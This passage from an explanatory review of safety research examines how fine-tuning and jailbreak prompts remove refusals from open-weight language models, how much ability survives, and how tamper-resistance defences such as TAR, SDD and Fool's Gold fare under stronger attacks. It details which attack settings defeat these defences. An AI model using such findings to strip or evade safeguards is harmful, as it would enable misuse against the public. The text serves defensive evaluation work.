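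| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.93 → 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.95 → 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.63 → 0.54 | 0.97 → 0.84 |

The two larger models lost more on the multiple-choice test and less on the written answers. On the multiple-choice test, the 72-billion-weight model lost 0.09, or 24% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 4% for the 7-billion-weight one. Even with only 1,000 questions, 0.09 would be about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The larger models may have lost more on this test because a learning rate suited to a 7-billion-weight model is too high for a 72-billion-weight one, or because their extra points came from less common knowledge that further training disturbs more easily. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the same fine-tuning can make larger models look either more or less robust,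 depending on the test.

### How much ability remains

The danger of a modified model depends more on what it can still do than on the share of its ability that it lost. A larger model can lose a bigger share than a smaller one and still be more capable. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 57.2% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning, and the 3-billion-weight one scored 44.9%. Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate cut the larger model's score by almost a fifth, to 45.8%, which was still slightly above the smaller model's original score.

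On the maths benchmark GSM8K, however, the same 7-billion-weight model fell to 33.2% at the middle rate, far below the original 3-billion-weight model's 81.0%. Careless fine-tuning can therefore cancel the advantage of size for some skills but not others.

After training on harmful examples, Dombrowski and colleagues' 70-billion-weight Llama models also did better than the original 3-billion-weight model on a knowledge test but gave lower-rated answers. They scored 0.82 on WMDP biology, compared with 0.66 for the smaller model, but Claude rated their trivia answers at 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the smaller model's.

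To combine willingness and knowledge in one figure, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the compliance rate by the WMDP score and call the result effective dangerous capability. For the Llama models trained on harmful examples, using the biology scores, it rises with size from

0.58 × 0.57 = 0.33

for the smallest to

0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

for the largest. Before fine-tuning, the same product was 0.01 and 0.03. The difference between the two versions, which the researchers call the safety gap, therefore grows from 0.32 to about 0.65. Tests on the original models would miss nearly all of this growth, because both refused almost everything. The smallest Qwen model is an exception. It already complied with 74% of the requests, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its knowledge score, so its effective dangerous capability fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

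The product is a rough estimate that assumes a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP. The researchers acknowledge that it may be too high if this assumption is wrong. The product also probably understates the effect of size. A model with no knowledge could score 0.46 on WMDP biology by always picking the longest option. The smallest Llama's 0.57 is only 0.11 above that, while the largest model's 0.85 is 0.39 above it.

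Murphy and colleagues advise companies and governments to treat the release of any model that users can fine-tune as the release of an equally capable version without safeguards. For large models, the assumption of equal capability is close to the measured results on multiple-choice knowledge tests but somewhat overstates how well the models write answers after fine-tuning. It is less accurate for small models. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, the OpenAI model whose MMLU score fell was GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, although OpenAI has not published the size of either.

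### Two conflicting results from prompts

Researchers have also tested whether more capable models lose less when prompts get around their refusals. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and found that the jailbreak tax was similarly high at all three sizes for most methods. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested five of the company's Claude models and found that the more capable models lost less. Averaged over 28 methods and five science tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

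The methods explain part of the disagreement. In the Llama experiments, the largest losses came from having another language model rewrite the prompt. If the rewrite confuses the question or drops necessary information, a larger model can't recover what is missing. In the Claude experiments, 19 of the methods hide the question in a cipher, so the model has to decode the text before it can answer, and decoding is itself a test of ability. On hard science questions, models that decoded more of the ciphers also answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

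Ciphers can't fully explain this, because the Claude models' losses from the other methods also dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. The models also differ, since the three Llama models belong to one generation and vary mainly in size, while the Claude comparison covers several releases and a change in how long the model reasons. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, so the Claude comparison is evidence about capability, which can improve through better training without any increase in size.

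Nikolić and colleagues left out questions that the model still refused, while Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over the whole test, so a refusal would lower the score. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result for each method, as a determined attacker might. This would reduce the measured loss for every model, but more for those that respond well to instructions about how to reason.

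Even the strongest Claude models lost more on some tasks than on others. To estimate how much reasoning each test needs, Zhu and colleagues compared the original models' accuracy with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on WMDP biology and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the prompts reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For the three most capable models, the rank correlation between the gain from reasoning and the loss in accuracy was 0.90. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

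In their preliminary test on a longer task, they added the jailbreak prompts to a version of Opus 4.6 that had already been trained not to refuse. The 40% average loss therefore measures how much the prompts reduced that version's performance, not how much ability it had lost relative to the released Opus 4.6.

The same distinction limits what either study can show about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does not add that burden to the question. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned only the 8- and 70-billion-weight Llama models, so at least above 70 billion weights, their finding that size gives no protection is based only on prompts.

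In both cases, if two models lose the same share of their accuracy, the one that started higher still ends higher. On GSM8K, the Llama model with 8 billion weights originally scored 82.1%, and the one with 405 billion scored 95.1%. Losing 40% of that accuracy would leave them at 49.3% and 57.1%. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average score under the jailbreak prompts on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 had without them.

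## Defences meant to make removal cost ability

The losses described so far are side effects of fine-tuning. Several research groups have tried to cause them on purpose, by preparing a model before release so that removing its refusals leaves it too damaged to be of much use. Such a defence involves two separate losses. The model should lose a lot of ability when an attacker removes its refusals, but little from the defence itself, because that earlier loss affects every user.

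### Blocking a harmful task

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task costs as much as starting from scratch. They measure what an attacker gains from the released model as

gain = best score from the released model − best score from a model with random weights

with the same number of training examples and the same search for good settings in both cases. If the gain is zero or less, the released model is no help with that task.

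One defence alternates between two training steps. The first simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on a harmful task. The second adjusts the model's starting weights so that this fine-tuning works less well, while preserving performance on a permitted task. In a small experiment with a tiny version of BERT, the permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. Even after trying 50 fine-tuning settings, simulated attackers did no better on the blocked task than if they had started from random weights. The model still identified professions well. The protection disappeared when the simulated fine-tuning was left out of training.

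Despite its name, a self-destructing model loses only the blocked task, which the developer has to define in advance and supply data for. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same approach to large chat models. Their method, TAR, minimises

λ₁ × (safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The choice of safety loss matters. When the researchers simply made the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the model resisted the first few steps of fine-tuning and then gave way. A different loss made it resist throughout the simulated attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They also point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it perfectly resistant, so a test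 of any defence has to include the ability that remains.

### Training a model to degrade

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-Degraded Defense, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning lower a model's general ability. It trains the model on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a well-written but unrelated answer, such as instructions for making coffee. The defended model responds to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. A variant whose answers begin with an explicit refusal gave similar protection.

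The researchers describe harmful fine-tuning as a contest between the harmful training answer, y₁, and the answer the model would otherwise have given, y₂:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the harmful request and r scores an answer by the attacker's standard. Fine-tuning raises this probability partly by making y₂ less likely. In an ordinary chat model y₂ is a refusal, so the model stops refusing, but in the defended model y₂ is a good answer, so Chen and colleagues expect that model to lose the ability to write good answers.

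The argument has a gap, because every term depends on the harmful request x. Making coffee instructions less likely after a harmful request doesn't necessarily make them less likely after a question about coffee. The paper also includes a theorem, but it establishes only that harmful fine-tuning lowers general ability under some conditions. The published proof relies on an inequality that can't be true, since its left side contains every term on the right plus others that are never negative. The theorem still holds, because other values satisfy the condition it needs, but experiments have to show whether real models behave this way.

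In the original tests, the defence worked well on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the undefended model gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 80.0% of requests, and the defended model gave none. For the base model, the shares were 43.3% without the defence and 18.1% with it. The table gives the scores on two tests of general ability, in percent.

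| Version | Base: MMLU | Base: OpenBookQA | Chat: MMLU | Chat: OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.87 | 31.40 | 46.35 | 33.40 |
| Defended | 45.78 | 31.80 | 47.04 | 33.00 |
| Defended, then harmless fine-tuning | 45.93 | 32.60 | 49.14 | 35.00 |
| Defended, then harmful fine-tuning | 25.79 | 13.40 | 29.33 | 13.80 |

The defence itself barely lowered scores on these tests, and harmless fine-tuning did no damage. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the defended base model's MMLU score by 44% in relative terms, to less than a point above guessing, and the defended chat model's by 38%. OpenBookQA scores fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, so missing knowledge alone can't explain them.

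The comparison doesn't include an undefended model given the same harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning alone may have caused some of the loss. In the 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, the undefended Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 47.0% on MMLU after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, slightly higher than before. The defence therefore probably contributed to the loss, although the two experiments used different training data.

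### A wider search for settings

Hossain and colleagues reimplemented the defence for TamperBench and partly reproduced the result. They found little effect at the original learning rate, so they trained the defence at a rate 40 times as high. The defended model then resisted fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and its MMLU-Pro score fell after fine-tuning on 50 or 100.

They then applied the full set of attacks, searching for the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. The search found versions that were both compliant and able, so removing the defence did not always damage the model. The average StrongREJECT score over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For the Llama model, it was at least 0.81, compared with 0.85 without the defence.

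With this defence, harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to damage the model under some training settings, while other settings remove the protection and preserve most of the model's ability. An attacker might give up after trying one setting, but probably not after trying forty. Another version of the defence might do better, since Hossain and colleagues changed its learning rate and used newer models than Chen and colleagues did. Three of the other defences they tested also ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models.

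### The price of the defences

Some defences reduce ability a lot, but the loss comes before any attack. The defended model mentioned earlier, which scored 18% on MMLU-Pro instead of 45%, is the TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct published by Tamirisa and colleagues. Its score fell by 60% in relative terms, which is about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The TAR paper's abstract describes ordinary abilities as preserved, but Hossain and colleagues note that the paper's results include a fall in MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%. A fine-tuned model with that relative drop (19%) would fail TamperBench's utility limit.

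The published TAR model was harder to modify. After the malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its highest StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR models themselves, the benefit was smaller. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and did not improve for the other two models.

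T-Vaccine safety-trains selected layers while disturbing the model's internal states in a harmful direction, so that the model learns to withstand such changes. It lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama 3 8B models from about 0.4 to about 0.08, slightly below the score expected from guessing. The defended chat model usually copied a solved example from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. Without the solved examples, it also refused ordinary questions. The T-Vaccine paper measured ability after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, so the defended model may not have been intended for use before that fine-tuning.

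After the attacks, the T-Vaccine versions of the Llama models still had average StrongREJECT scores of at least 0.70. The utility limit is not very informative here, because it compares the attacked model with one that already scored at chance. If a defence ruins the model for everyone, though, an attacker can simply start from a different model.

### Making only the harmful answers unreliable

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft tried a narrower defence, which leaves general ability alone and aims to make a model's harmful answers untrustworthy once its safety training is removed. He designed it mainly against attacks that remove refusals by editing the weights, without any training examples.

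During training, the program simulates such an edit and teaches the altered model to write fluent answers with one critical detail wrong. Other parts of the loss keep the unaltered model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before. To test whether a behaviour can stay dormant until the edit, Russinovich first used a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. Qwen3-14B produced the phrase in 0.55% of its replies before the edit and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training instead of the simulated edit, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of replies before the edit and 0.14% after it.

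He then defended eight models and removed their refusals with newly computed edits. GPT-4.1 judged whether their answers to chemical and biological requests had a fatal flaw, meaning an error that makes the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. Another test combined the most common details from 64 answers to the same request to see whether they formed a correct procedure. The table shows five of the models.

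| Model | Fatal flaws, undefended | Fatal flaws, defended | Correct procedures from 64 answers, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% | – |

Seven of the eight models met the targets Russinovich set in advance, and Qwen3.5-9B did not. The last column is based on only 24 requests per model, but the gap between 2 successes for Qwen3-14B and 15 for Qwen3.5-27B is large. Voting can still recover the correct details when a model's errors vary from one answer to the next, but this is harder when the model keeps repeating the same error.

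The released models kept their general ability. Their MMLU scores stayed within sampling error of the original models' scores, and their GSM8K scores fell by at most 2 points. The clearest side effect was that gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about 5 percentage points more often on harmless questions about laboratory protocols.

These errors barely lowered scores on StrongREJECT, which tends to pass detailed but false answers. On 50 of its requests, the stripped Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Of the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% had fatal flaws with the defence, compared with 38% without it.

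### Fine-tuning the defended model

Russinovich also fine-tuned the stripped Qwen3-14B to see whether its answers would recover, and gave an undefended copy the same training. He measured how many of the critical details the answers stated correctly.

| Further training | Fatal flaws, defended | Correct details, defended | Correct details, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
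| Correct answers to harmless requests | 42.4% | 16.0% | – |
| Another model's unchecked harmful answers | 29.5% | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| Harmful answers with deliberate errors | 86.7% | 14.8% | 16.1% |

Training on harmless data halved the fatal flaws because the answers became vaguer, but it restored no correct details. Training on another model's harmful answers repaired much of the damage, and the defended and undefended copies ended up almost equal. The defence therefore offers little protection against someone who has another source of reasonably accurate answers.

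The last column also provides some of the most direct evidence on how fine-tuning affects answers to questions that a model used to refuse. The edit had already removed the undefended copy's refusals. Fine-tuning that copy on harmful answers lowered its share of correct details from 52.6% to 37.9%, a relative drop of 28%, and fine-tuning it on answers with deliberate errors lowered the share to 16.1%. Even without a special defence, a model can lose accuracy on harmful requests because the training answers are poor. This is one experiment on one model, and the result depended on who wrote the training answers.

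Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance but not correctness left the false answers largely in place. After two versions of this training, 62.5% and 53.0% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, compared with less than 10% for undefended models.

The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model judged the answers. An expert who checked a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws but also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed, including some from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit. Flawed procedures can still be unsafe. An audit classed 6.9% of the defended models' outputs as potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

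The defence also has no effect on prompts that get around refusals. It can protect only new releases, because if the original weights are already public, an attacker can use those instead. People who innocently download a modified copy could receive confident false answers without warning.

### Defences under changed tests

Claims of durable protection often depend on which attacks the researchers chose. The standard critique is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024). Russinovich takes from it the rule that a test is misleading unless it states what the attacker can do and recomputes the attack against the defended model. Hossain and colleagues cite it as evidence that unreliable tests have led to contested and overturned conclusions. They also cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance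 to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

TamperBench shows how testing only a weak attack can make a defence look successful. One defence it tests, Booster, is meant to reduce how much a model learns from each step of harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the defences they tuned scored at least 0.82.

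The tests of Fool's Gold followed the rule about recomputing attacks and included several attacks that its author designed to defeat it. But the fine-tuning results come from a single model, and he did not test the adaptive fine-tuning attacks that he says have defeated earlier defences as a class. He has not released any of the defended models, so outside researchers would have to train their own to check the results.
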